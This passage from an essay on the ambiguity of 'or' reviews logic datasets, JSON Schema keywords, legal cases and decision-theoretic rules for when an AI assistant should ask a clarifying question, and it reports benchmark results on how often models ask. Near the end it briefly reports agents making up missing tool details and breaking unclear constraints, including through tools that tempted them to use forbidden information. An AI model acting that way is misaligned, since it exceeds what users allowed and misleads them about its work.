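In FOLIO, about three-quarters of the ambiguous items also had an incorrect formula. This may be partly because some items are stories of about six sentences, which are more likely to contain both an ambiguity and an error. In MALLS, ambiguous items were no more likely than others to have an incorrect formula.

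"Either ... or" is one of six common kinds of ambiguity that the reviewers labelled. The paper doesn't count them separately, so these figures don't show how often "or" was the problem.

One of the paper's examples of an ambiguous sentence is "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds". The choice of reading matters even though no animal is both, because a program that checks proofs uses only what the formulas contain. Suppose another premise is that Coco, one of Peter's pets, is a monkey, and the question is whether Coco is a bird. The answer is "false" with the exclusive formula but "unknown" with the inclusive one, because the premises then don't rule out that Coco is both.

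One of the corrections resembles the file example. A story about a school club has a rule for "all young children and teenagers in this club" who want to further their education. The original formula joined the two groups with exclusive "or", which the reviewers changed to inclusive "or". The formula needs "or" even though the English has "and", because the rule covers members of either group. Few people would count as both a young child and a teenager, so the mistake was mostly harmless. The same formula with "encrypted" and "older than a year" would miss the 12 files that are both.

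The corrections changed the models' scores. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, went from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO when the reviewers used their corrected formulas, and it scored 82.7% on the unambiguous items alone. Some of the gain from 74.2% to 82.7% probably comes from no longer penalising defensible readings, although ambiguous sentences may also be harder to translate in other ways.

Another way to find ambiguous sentences is to translate each one into a formula several times and have a program check whether the formulas are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translated each of 64 hemodialysis requirements five times. The check flagged 12 as ambiguous, and none after the system had clarified the wording. One recurring problem was overlapping ranges, such as "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", which both include 200. The experiment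 didn't single out "or", but a flow of exactly 200 mL/min, like a file that is both encrypted and old, fits two descriptions that the writer may have thought of as separate.

But agreement between translations doesn't show they are right. A model that always read "or" as exclusive would produce five equivalent formulas, and all five would spare the 12 files.

### "anyOf" and "oneOf"

Some computer languages make the writer choose a reading. Developers often use JSON Schema, a language for describing the form data must take, to specify what an AI assistant can pass to a tool. JSON Schema has no keyword for plain "or". With `anyOf`, the data must match at least one of the listed descriptions, and with `oneOf` it must match exactly one.

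The documentation illustrates `oneOf` with two descriptions, "a multiple of 5" and "a multiple of 3". The table adds what `anyOf` would do with the same numbers:

| Number | `anyOf` | `oneOf` |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | accepted | accepted |
| 9 | accepted | accepted |
| 2 | rejected | rejected |
| 15 | accepted | rejected |

The documentation labels `oneOf` as "XOR", but `oneOf` accepts a value only if it matches exactly one description, unlike the chain of xors that gives the wrong result with three names. If a third description were "a multiple of 2", the number 30 would match all three, so a chain of xors would accept it but `oneOf` would reject it.

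For the report, a developer could require the list of recipients to contain Dana or to contain Priya. A list with both names passes under `anyOf`, but under `oneOf` the software rejects it before any email goes out. This prevents an unwanted second email, but the developer has to choose the keyword in advance and may not know what a particular user will want.

The documentation recommends `anyOf` where possible, because `oneOf` requires the software to check every description, which can take longer. Although this reason is unrelated to what people mean by "or", the advice is also sensible for descriptions that might overlap. A developer who used `oneOf` for "encrypted" and "older than a year" would exclude the 12 files that are both, perhaps without realising it.

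### Software requirements

Requirements documents are written instructions that tell programmers what a system must do. Tjong and Berry, in *Can Rules of Inferences Resolve Coordination Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Specification?*, give examples from industrial documents. In one, if the user asks to close a window or exit the system with uncommitted changes, the system must prompt the user to commit or cancel them. Tjong and Berry think the first "or" is probably inclusive and the second probably exclusive, but that "only the customer can say for sure".

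Their guesses fit the pattern in earlier experiments. The "or" between closing a window and exiting the system is in an "if" clause, where people tend to read it inclusively. The "or" between committing and cancelling joins two actions that rule each other out.

Another of Tjong and Berry's examples is a requirement that the system not delete data or log files without approval from an operator or other appropriate staff. They read this as protecting both kinds of file and requiring only one person's approval, but again they would check with the customer. If the customer wanted two people to approve each deletion, a system built on Tjong and Berry's reading would delete logs with only one person's approval.

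People who work with requirements can read the same logical word differently, though the survey evidence for this is about "if", not "or". *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) asked 104 practitioners about 12 conditional clauses. They disagreed about whether a condition is only sufficient or also necessary, even when they knew how the system behaved. So some of them might take "If a file is encrypted or older than a year, delete it" to mean that all other files must stay. The survey can't show whether they would also disagree about the 12 files.

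People may not notice that they have chosen a reading. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) calls this unrecognized disambiguation, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. The paper cites a rule of thumb that an error costing X to fix in the requirements costs about 10X during coding and 200X once the software is in use. These figures are for software errors in general. The harm from misreading an "or" depends much more on what the instruction is about. If the assistant has only listed the files, the user can correct it with one message, but if it has deleted them, the user may not be able to get them back.

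### Fines, leases and bankruptcy

A misread "or" once led to a prisoner's release. A US statute allowed federal courts to punish contempt of court by "fine or imprisonment". In 1942 a court found a man guilty of intimidating a witness and sentenced him to both six months in prison and a $500 fine. He went to prison on September 28, and his attorney paid the fine on October 1. Later that day the court realised its mistake and tried to cancel the fine and keep the prison sentence.

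The U.S. Supreme Court ordered Bradley's release in *In re Bradley* (1943). He had paid the fine in full, which satisfied one of the two alternative penalties, so the lower court had no power to impose the other. Chief Justice Stone dissented, arguing that Bradley had lost nothing because he was free to take his money back.

Because the court had imposed both penalties, it lost the one it wanted to keep. An assistant could run into a similar problem if it books both the nine o'clock and the ten o'clock train and then tries to cancel one, because the only ticket it can still cancel may be the one the user wanted.

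The case doesn't prove that "or" means "not both". A court needs legal authority for any punishment it imposes. If the statute didn't grant the power to impose both punishments, the sentence was unlawful even if "or" was inclusive. An assistant with permission to send a report to Dana or Priya is in a similar position if it may do only what the user has explicitly allowed.

Litigation continued after the decision. In *United States v. Robert Sampogne and Steven Maltese*, two men who had received both penalties in 1975 challenged their sentences on the same grounds. They had spent three days in prison before paying their fines. Congress added "or both" to the statute in 2002, according to the U.S. Code's *Power of court* (2021).

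By contrast, the U.S. Code's *Rules of construction* for bankruptcy say that "or" is "not exclusive", and a Senate report explains that a party who "may do (a) or (b)" may do either or both. The rule even covers "either ... or". Creditors can force a company into bankruptcy proceedings if each of them is "either a holder of a claim" or an indenture trustee representing such a holder. In *Grey v. Federated Group Inc*, the court held that these categories aren't mutually exclusive, although they would be under the convention in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*.

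A contract may not come with a rule for reading "or". Adams and Kaye describe *SouthTrust Bank v. Copeland One*, a case about a lease that gave SouthTrust the exclusive right to operate "an ATM or any other type of banking facility" at a shopping mall. When the landlord leased space to another bank, SouthTrust claimed that it alone could run a branch there. The Alabama Supreme Court found the "or" ambiguous. Because SouthTrust had written the lease, the court chose the reading that favoured the landlord, under which SouthTrust didn't have exclusive rights to both an ATM and a branch.

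Adams and Kaye think the court reached the right reading for the wrong reason. In their view, the clause could only mean one or the other, but not both. But they doubt that SouthTrust intended this, since it would have had to remove its ATM before opening another facility. They suggest that the lease should have said "an ATM and, at its discretion, any other type of banking facility". Their evidence does not fully support their claim that the clause is unambiguous. The grammar book they rely on treats "not both" as an implicature, even after "either", and evidence about what the parties wanted can override an implicature.

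### Wordings that remove the doubt

A writer can usually settle the question with a few words. The table shows what each wording adds to "Send the report to Dana or Priya":

| Wording | Extra words | May the assistant send it to both? |
|---|---|---|
| "either Dana or Priya" | 1 | Probably not |
| "Dana and/or Priya" | 1 | Yes |
| "Dana or Priya, or both" | 2 | Yes |
| "Dana or Priya, but not both" | 3 | No |
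| "exactly one of Dana and Priya" | 3 | No |
| "exactly 1 of these: Dana, Priya" | 3 | No |

Tjong and Berry recommend "either A or B" for the exclusive meaning. The phrase is short but unreliable, since Nicolae and colleagues found that such forms remain ambiguous, and a bankruptcy court would read it inclusively. "But not both" is two words longer than "either" but makes the exclusive meaning explicit.

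"And/or" has a definite meaning, "one or the other or both", but many people who write about legal drafting dislike it, and it can cause trouble in translation. *Matrix and graphical representation of the primary headache syndromes* turns criteria for diagnosing headaches into logic. It generally treats "and/or" as "or", but keeps "nausea and/or vomiting" as a single item.

Adams and Kaye advise against "and/or" in obligations. "Acme shall hire Roe and/or Doe" obscures that hiring one of them is enough. They prefer "or", followed if necessary by "and may hire both Roe and Doe". An instruction to send a report would then read "Send it to Dana or Priya, and you may send it to both". This is longer than "or both", but it separates what the assistant must do from what it may do.

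Adding "or both" may not remove all doubt either, since some participants in the game-show experiment still made choices that fit the exclusive reading after hearing the phrase.

For longer lists, stating a number works best. "But not both" doesn't work with three names, and without a number, a user who wants any two of four people to get the report would have to list six pairs. "Exactly 2 of these: Dana, Priya, Sam, Lee" is much shorter. "Exactly" matters because "2" alone can mean "at least 2", as when a job applicant who needs two references sends three.

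None of these wordings settles whether several items may be split between the two options. Adams and Kaye point out that "Able or Baker shall submit invoices to Charlie" could require one person to submit all the invoices or let the two share them. "Send the invoices to Dana or Priya, but not both" has the same problem, since the assistant could send half the invoices to each person without sending any invoice to both. "Send all the invoices to the same person, Dana or Priya" rules out splitting them.

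With descriptions, the user may need no extra words. "Delete every encrypted file and every file older than a year" is as long as the original instruction and clearly covers all 58 files, because a file that is both is still an encrypted file. But replacing "or" with "and" in the original would cover only 12. To cover the 46 files that fit only one description, the user would have to add "but not both" to the original.

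A user could also follow the bankruptcy rule by telling the assistant once that "or" always allows both. That would shorten later instructions, but it would give the wrong reading for the two trains unless the user remembered to make an exception.

Adams and Kaye don't think drafters should remove every ambiguity. If a seller promises to have complied with "all laws applicable to the Business or the Acquired Assets", nobody is likely to think that the seller complied with only one of the two sets of laws, and spelling this out would make the contract harder to read. "Or both" would add just as little to the file instruction. "But not both" is more useful in "Send the report to Dana or Priya" if the user wants only one person to see it, because nothing else in the instruction rules out sending it to both.

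## When an assistant should ask which reading is meant

If a user writes only "Send the report to Dana or Priya", the assistant can ask whether both people should have it. Asking interrupts the user and delays the report, so it is worth doing only if the mistakes it prevents would, on average, do more harm than the interruption and delay.

### Comparing three costs

The rule below applies a standard idea from decision theory to "or". It is an inference, not a published result, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

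Some users who give this instruction want exactly one person to have the report, some want both to have it, and the rest don't mind. Let p be the chance that the user wants exactly one and s the chance that they want both, which leaves 1 − p − s for not minding. Sending the report to one person when the user wanted both costs U. Sending it to both when the user wanted one costs O. Asking costs c. The assistant's three choices then have these expected costs:

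- Sending it to one person costs s × U.
- Sending it to both costs p × O.
- Asking first costs c, assuming that the answer settles the matter.

Users who would be happy with either action add nothing to the first two losses. The assistant should ask only if c is the smallest of the three.

Suppose c = 1, so one unit is the nuisance of answering one question. Let U = 5 and O = 10. O is larger because the user can still forward a missing report but can't unsend an unwanted one.

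| p | s | Send it to one | Send it to both | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | Send it to one |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Send it to one |

In the first row, asking is worthwhile even though 40% of users don't mind either way and gain nothing by answering. In the second row, the user is just as likely to object to a second email, but asking is no longer worthwhile. With these values, the assistant should ask only if s is above 0.2 (c divided by U) and p is above 0.1 (c divided by O).

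When s is zero, sending the report to one person is safe, however large p and O are. This matches the truth table, where exactly one recipient satisfies both readings. The inclusive reading allows sending the report to both people, but it doesn't mean the user wants that. So an assistant may have no reason to ask even when it has no idea which reading the user meant.

s is probably small, because a user who wanted both would normally have written "and". In Ariel and Mauri's recordings, about 8% of uses of "or" meant "both, or any one of them". That figure covers all kinds of sentences, so it is only a rough guide to instructions, but it is well below 0.2.

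### Correcting a mistake afterwards

The rule treats the assistant's first action as final, but the assistant could send the report to Dana, tell the user, and send it to Priya if the user objects. If a correction repairs the mistake completely and takes the user no more effort than answering a question, then U equals c. Sending the report to one person first then has an expected loss of s × c, which is less than c unless the user is certain to want both, so asking is never the better choice.

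A deadline can keep U high. If Priya needs the report for a meeting in ten minutes, a correction an hour later is no use. A correction also can't help if the assistant has already emailed the report to both people.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that takes possible user corrections into account when deciding whether to ask a question. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answers and estimates how good its next action would be. It then compares asking with acting at once and perhaps being corrected, subtracting a penalty for the messages, and takes the better option.

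One experiment tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, first with the assistant's answer as final and then with users who could correct it. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it, while every other method needed more. Another language model simulated the users, so the experiment doesn't show how much real people mind making corrections.

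### The value of information

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of learning something before acting its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an AI agent should ask a question q:

value of q = (expected result after hearing the answer) − (expected result of acting now)

The agent asks only if this value is greater than the cost of the question. In the example with Dana and Priya, a full answer removes all the expected cost of a mistake, so its value equals the cost of the best guess, which is 1.5 in the first row of the table, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third. The three-cost rule is therefore a simple case of this formula.

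*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity expected regret and tests whether people act on it. In one experiment, 125 participants chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list one kind of drink, or ask what the customer was after. When the full list was long, people asked more often if they had no hint of the customer's preference. When it was short, having no hint made them more likely to list everything but had no clear effect on how often they asked. A short list suits any customer and takes little effort to give, so it makes the question unnecessary, much as sending the report to one person does when s is zero.

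Their model gives the chance of asking as

P(ask) = Logistic(τ × (expected regret − c))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when the regret equals c. Fitting the model to people's choices gave τ = 3.60 and c = 0.18. If a perfect reply is worth 1, listing everything lost 0.32 when the list was long and 0.11 when it was short. With no hint about the customer, listing everything is still the best guess, so these losses are also the expected regret. The formula then gives a 62% chance of asking when the list is long and 44% when it is short. People seem to become gradually more likely to ask as the expected regret rises, instead of switching at a sharp threshold.

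A second experiment is more relevant to assistants because it used directives. The 118 participants included in the analysis read scenarios such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They rated how likely they would be to give each of several responses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings for asking a clarification question were about 20 points higher with some uncertainty than with none, but further uncertainty made no difference. They were about 4 points higher when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The directives were unclear about which object was meant, how to do the task or when to finish it, so the experiment supports the general trade-off but doesn't show how people respond to "or".

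The value of information differs from the amount of information in an answer. If s is zero and p is 0.5, asking "Do you want only one of them to have it?" yields one bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can. Its value is still zero, because the assistant should send the report to one person either way. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which tests whether agents ask people for the right facts, controls for this problem by including some facts that leave the best plan unchanged. A program calculates the regret that could result from not knowing each fact.

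*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. Its agent is meant to ask only when the answer should also improve its use of software tools, which would screen out some pointless questions. In the paper's main example, the agent asks after a tool call fails. An ambiguous "or" wouldn't cause such a failure, because an email program would accept either Dana's address or Priya's.

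Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches by making a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain. They also tested a method that keeps asking questions until its estimate of the user's intent is certain enough. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, both came close to REVOIR in answer quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

### When the conversational account predicts doubt

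Grice and his successors were explaining what hearers infer, not when they should ask questions. The predictions here are therefore inferences from their theories.

On the conversational account, a hearer can get from "or" to "not both" only by assuming that the speaker has an opinion about both. Three situations make that assumption doubtful:

- The user may have no view about both. Someone who just needs a person in finance to see the report may not care whether one or two people do. This makes p smaller without making s larger, so it is a reason to doubt "not both" but not a reason to ask.
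- The user may never have considered both. On being asked, they might remember that Dana and Priya sit on the same committee and want both to have the report, or they might realise that one of them shouldn't see the other's copy. Either p or s could be larger than the wording suggests.
- The user may be relaying someone else's request, as in "Marta says to send it to Dana or Priya". People normally know whether they themselves require two emails, but this user may not know whether Marta does, or may have paraphrased her carelessly. That raises s. It may also make the question useless, because only Marta can answer it.

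Research on "some" gives mixed support for the idea that hearers track what the speaker knows. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) modelled hearers as working backward from an utterance to the situation that would have led a sensible speaker to choose it, and found that the speaker's knowledge affected how people interpreted "some" and numbers. But *Distinctions between primary and secondary scalar implicatures* (Dieuleveut, Chemla and Spector, 2019) found that people could infer that the speaker believed "not all" even when nothing presented the speaker as well-informed. If "or" works the same way, people may feel less doubt about "not both" than the account says they should. An assistant that made the same mistake would send the report to one person, which is usually the safest choice anyway.

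In other cases the account predicts no doubt about "both". Incompatible options, as in "Set the thermostat to 19 or 20 degrees", can't both happen. When "or" is inside a downward-entailing description, the inference to "not both" doesn't arise, so "Invite everyone who works in sales or speaks French" includes French speakers in sales, just as the file-deletion instruction covered files that fit both descriptions. An assistant might still ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, even though the wording is fairly clear, because the possible loss is large. If a misreading has a 2% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss is 2, which is greater than the inconvenience of a question.

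An explicit "or both" also removes the doubt. The user has said that two emails are fine, so p is zero and sending the report to both people does no harm. On Aloni and Ciardelli's account, emailing only one person is still an option, so s is also zero and the assistant can email either person or both.

### What the other accounts predict

The accounts disagree about what the assistant is unsure of, and about whether the user could clear it up. These predictions, too, are inferences from the theories:

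| Account | What is uncertain in "Send it to Dana or Priya" | Could the user say? | "Everyone who works in sales or speaks French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational implicature | Whether the user would mind a second email | Not always | No doubt: includes people who are both |
| Silent "only" (exhaustification) | Where the "only" applies, if there is one | Yes, if they intended one structure | Little doubt: hearers leave it out |
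| Two senses of "or" (lexical ambiguity) | Which sense the user meant | Yes, if they intended one sense | The same doubt, unless the context settles it |
| "Exactly one" as the only meaning | Nothing | No need to ask | No doubt: leaves out people who are both |

These differences matter less for the two-email question than they seem to. Sending the report to one person is right wherever a silent "only" applies, because the second email is then unnecessary or forbidden. It is also right if "or" always means "exactly one", or if "or" has two senses and the user meant the exclusive one. A user who wants both emails sent must be using the inclusive sense of "or", or a sentence with no silent "only".

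In Aloni and Ciardelli's account, an order with "or" must offer each action on its own as an option. They imagine a seminar where every student has to take an oral exam and also either give a presentation or write a paper. "To pass the seminar, write a paper or take an oral exam" would misdescribe the rules, because nobody can pass with a paper and no oral exam. Likewise, a user who required both emails would have used the wrong word. People sometimes do that, so an assistant shouldn't set s to exactly zero.

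The choice of theory could change what the assistant does when "or" appears in a description. An assistant that treated "or" as having two senses might ask whether to invite French speakers in sales. One that relied on the conversational account would invite them without asking, and one that took "exactly one" to be the only meaning would leave them out, also without asking.

Users' answers could also provide evidence about whether "or" has two senses. If it does, users asked "Did you mean only one of them?" should usually know, because they chose a sense when they wrote the instruction. On the conversational account, some should reply that they hadn't thought about it. Such replies would favour that account, though a defender of two senses could say that people aren't always aware which sense they used.

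### Doubt about which person

A user who wants only one of the two people to have the report may still have a particular person in mind. In *On choice-offering imperatives*, Aloni calls orders that leave the choice to the hearer "choice-offering" and distinguishes them from orders in which "or" merely presents alternatives.

Kaufmann argues that an order with "or" offers a choice unless the speaker adds something to prevent this. In one of her examples, miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and someone tells the hearer to find out which one and then "block shaft A or shaft B accordingly". Without "accordingly", she says, the order suggests that either shaft will do, even though everyone can see that only one will. A reviewer of her paper disagreed, but she reports that other speakers shared her judgement. If she is right, an assistant can normally assume that a plain "Dana or Priya" leaves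 the choice to it.

When there is reason to think otherwise, the assistant needs a separate calculation. Let q be the chance that the user wants one particular person, and W the loss from picking the wrong one. If the user does want one particular person, a random pick will be wrong half the time, so the expected loss from guessing is q × W ÷ 2. If q is 0.3 and W is 10, that is 1.5, so asking "Which of them?" is worthwhile if the loss from asking is 1. This question can be worth asking even when s is zero and there is no point in asking about both.

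One message, "Dana, Priya or both?", can settle both doubts. If s is 0.1 and U is 5, the expected loss from sending too few emails is 0.5. If q is 0.12 and W is 10, the expected loss from picking the wrong person is 0.6. Neither is large enough to justify a question, but their total of 1.1 is just enough to justify the combined one.

Asking the user doesn't help if they can't answer. Someone who writes "Dana or Priya, I forget who handles this" doesn't know which person is right, so the assistant should check the staff directory or ask a colleague. Kaufmann discusses a similar example from the philosopher Hans Kamp, in which a speaker lets someone pillage one of two cities but tells them to consult the speaker's secretary first. Only one of the cities is actually allowed, and the hearer has to find out which from the secretary.

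### Are the probabilities too hard to estimate?

One objection to the rule is that an assistant can't know p and s. Dong and colleagues' agent had the same problem, because it relied on a language model's estimates of how likely each possibility was. These estimates were reasonably accurate for guessing an animal but less accurate for diagnosing an illness.

Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash that combined animal guessing and diagnosis, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 per question. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that accurately estimated the value of its questions could have matched that by not asking, so this one presumably overestimated their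 value.

The downsides of asking and of guessing wrong are hard to estimate too. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that there is "no obvious common currency" for comparing wasting someone's time with breaking down the wrong door. They also note that asking can have social downsides, such as looking incompetent to a superior, which their experiments didn't vary.

One reply is that the assistant doesn't need exact figures. In the worked example, it only needs to know whether s is above or below 0.2. If s is clearly below 0.2, it should send the report to one person without estimating p. This is useful because a model's estimate of p may be unstable, given how much thinking time changed the readings of "or" in Kou and colleagues' experiments.

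Misjudging s near the threshold also does little harm. If s is really 0.22 and the assistant estimates 0.18, it sends the report to one person. The expected loss is 1.1, compared with 1 for asking. A larger error does more harm. If s is really 0.6 and the assistant estimates 0.1, the expected loss is 3, three times that of asking. An assistant should therefore be more careful when people often use an instruction loosely, or when U is high because a correction would come too late.

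Another reply is to check the estimates against cases where the right answer is known. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, do this for robots with a technique called conformal prediction. They run the system on labelled tasks, record how much probability it gives to the correct actions, and use these records to set a cutoff. In later tasks, the robot keeps every action that passes the cutoff. If these tasks resemble the labelled ones, the kept actions include the right one in a chosen share of tasks, such as 95%. The robot acts if one action remains, asks the user if several remain, and asks a person to show it what to do if only "none of the above" remains.

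This makes the probabilities more trustworthy, but a system that only counts the remaining actions doesn't weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question. Yuan and colleagues deliberately calibrate their system to keep every suitable action, so that it doesn't guess at a preference the user hasn't stated. For a user who doesn't mind how many people get the report, "send it to one" and "send it to both" are both suitable. A system that followed this procedure would keep both actions and ask, even though the user would accept either.

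## Whether assistants ask when they should

A question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to save more trouble than the interruption causes. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models make this trade-off in a game with a fixed penalty for each question.

### Build What I Mean

In the game Build What I Mean, a model receives written instructions for placing coloured blocks on a grid. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" next to it. Builders tend to assume that a new structure matches the previous one, so the natural guess is that those two are also blue.

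Two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, each give 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. The natural guess about what is missing is always right for Pia but right only a third of the time for Lisa. After each build, the model sees the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn how far to trust that guess with each speaker.

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per instruction, which costs 5 points and gets a correct answer. If p is the chance of building the right structure without asking, the average results are:

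- Building at once earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points.
- Asking and then building correctly earns 10 − 5 = 5 points.

Asking is better when 20p − 10 is less than 5, that is, when p is below 75%. With Pia, a model that has learned to trust the natural guess never needs to ask. With Lisa, the natural guess loses about 3 points on average, so the model should ask about every omission.

The table shows results for three models and, in the last three rows, for hypothetical builders who never misplace a block. The models' scores are calculated from the questions they asked, their accuracy and the scoring rules.

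| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never asks, always makes the natural guess | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every omission | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

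GPT-5.1 almost never asked questions. Gemini and Claude asked Pia nearly as often as Lisa, although Pia's omissions were harmless. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but earned fewer points, because it lost nearly 120 points per session by asking questions.

All three models earned less than a builder who never asks and always makes the natural guess. Some of this shortfall came from building mistakes, since Gemini asked about nearly every omission and still got 14% of the structures wrong. When an answer doesn't guarantee success, asking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct structure by more than 25 percentage points.

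GPT-5.1 did detect the difference between the speakers, even though it hardly ever asked questions. In a separate experiment, the models couldn't ask questions and instead rated their certainty from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude.

How often the models asked also depended on the penalty for asking. In a pilot with no penalty, they asked about almost every omission. Real users seldom tell an assistant how much a question would bother them, so the assistant has to guess.

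Bila and colleagues compare the models with people who did the same building task. Half of the people (40) typed at least one question, and these 40 asked on 27.5% of trials with Pia and 37.1% with Lisa. Nobody answered their questions, and they lost no points for asking. They averaged 5.5 questions per 20 instructions with Pia and 7.4 with Lisa, a difference of about two, compared with one for Claude. People seem to have adapted more than Claude did, but the comparison is rough because the incentives were different and the total of 168 questions from all three models implies only four sessions per model.

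None of the instructions contains "or", and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. The game also has no safe option, because a builder who doesn't know whether the blocks should be blue or green has to pick one. But an assistant told "Send the report to Dana or Priya" can satisfy both readings with a single email.

The failure to adapt to the speaker is more likely to carry over. Suppose one user adds "or both" whenever both would be fine, while a colleague writes "or" loosely and sometimes wants both. An assistant should ask the colleague more often, but Gemini and Claude might well ask the two equally often.

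### How often models ask

Outside this game, researchers have mostly found that models ask too little. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave chat models writing tasks with contradictory requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. When a task contained one or two contradictions, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the six models tested, but it pointed out the problem in only 45% of cases, asking the user what to do in 36% and choosing a solution itself in 9%.

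Both models usually answered correctly when asked directly whether an instruction contained a contradiction. But like GPT-5.1 in the block game, they often detected a problem without asking about it. An ambiguous "or" gives a model even less reason to ask, because it doesn't make the task impossible.

Agents that carry out longer tasks also differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of workplace tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The ideal rate may be below 100%, because an agent can complete some of these tasks correctly without the missing information.

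The timing of questions may matter more for "or". GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. If one of the earlier actions was to email both Dana and Priya, the question would come too late.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents tended to make up missing details that their tools needed instead of asking for them. It also cites a comparison of ten language models that all asked too little, especially later in a conversation.

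The software around a model also affects how often it asks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined five models with four harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with context and carry out its actions. Each combination ran on 48 tasks, first with complete instructions and then with part of the goal, background or constraints left out or made ambiguous. When the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw, but in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A developer who measures how often a model asks in one product therefore can't assume the same rate in another.

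### What agents miss when they don't ask

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under complete instructions. The table shows the outcomes for goals and constraints. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the task and respects all the constraints, including any the instructions left out.

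| What was unclear | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents tend to get stuck when they have no clear goal, which makes the problem obvious. When a constraint is unclear, they usually finish the job but often break the constraint, and they seldom ask about it. Answers to the questions agents did ask would have helped much more with missing goals than with unclear constraints.

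A user who wants only one person to have the report, but writes plain "or", has left the "not both" constraint unclear. These results suggest that an agent would rarely ask about it. They don't suggest that it would break the constraint in more than half of cases, because the experiment's tasks included tools that tempted agents to use forbidden information or go beyond what the user allowed, whereas sending a second email is extra work that the user hasn't clearly requested.

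Asking can make a large difference when a goal is missing a lot of detail. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. Each task starts with an incomplete request. The agent questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further help, and succeeds only if the software passes every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions before starting | Complete requirements from the start |
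|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that could ask questions, passed 67% of the tasks. These results show the value of asking, but the models were instructed to ask, so the results don't show whether they would have done so on their own. The gain from asking about "or" should also be much smaller, because "Dana or Priya" leaves very few possibilities, while an agent can hardly guess what format a client's data will be in.

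*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on programming tasks often levels off or falls as the number of questions grows, while users have more to answer. Models may also misunderstand the answers they get. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models were later wrong about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

Developers can train models to judge better when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses programming and database tasks with three to five hidden gaps each. After training that rewarded useful questions, a model found the gaps better, asked a smaller share of pointless questions and succeeded more often. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it was right about whether to ask 83.95% of the time. The second figure is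 important because an agent that asked about everything would score 100% on the first.

### Questions in real use

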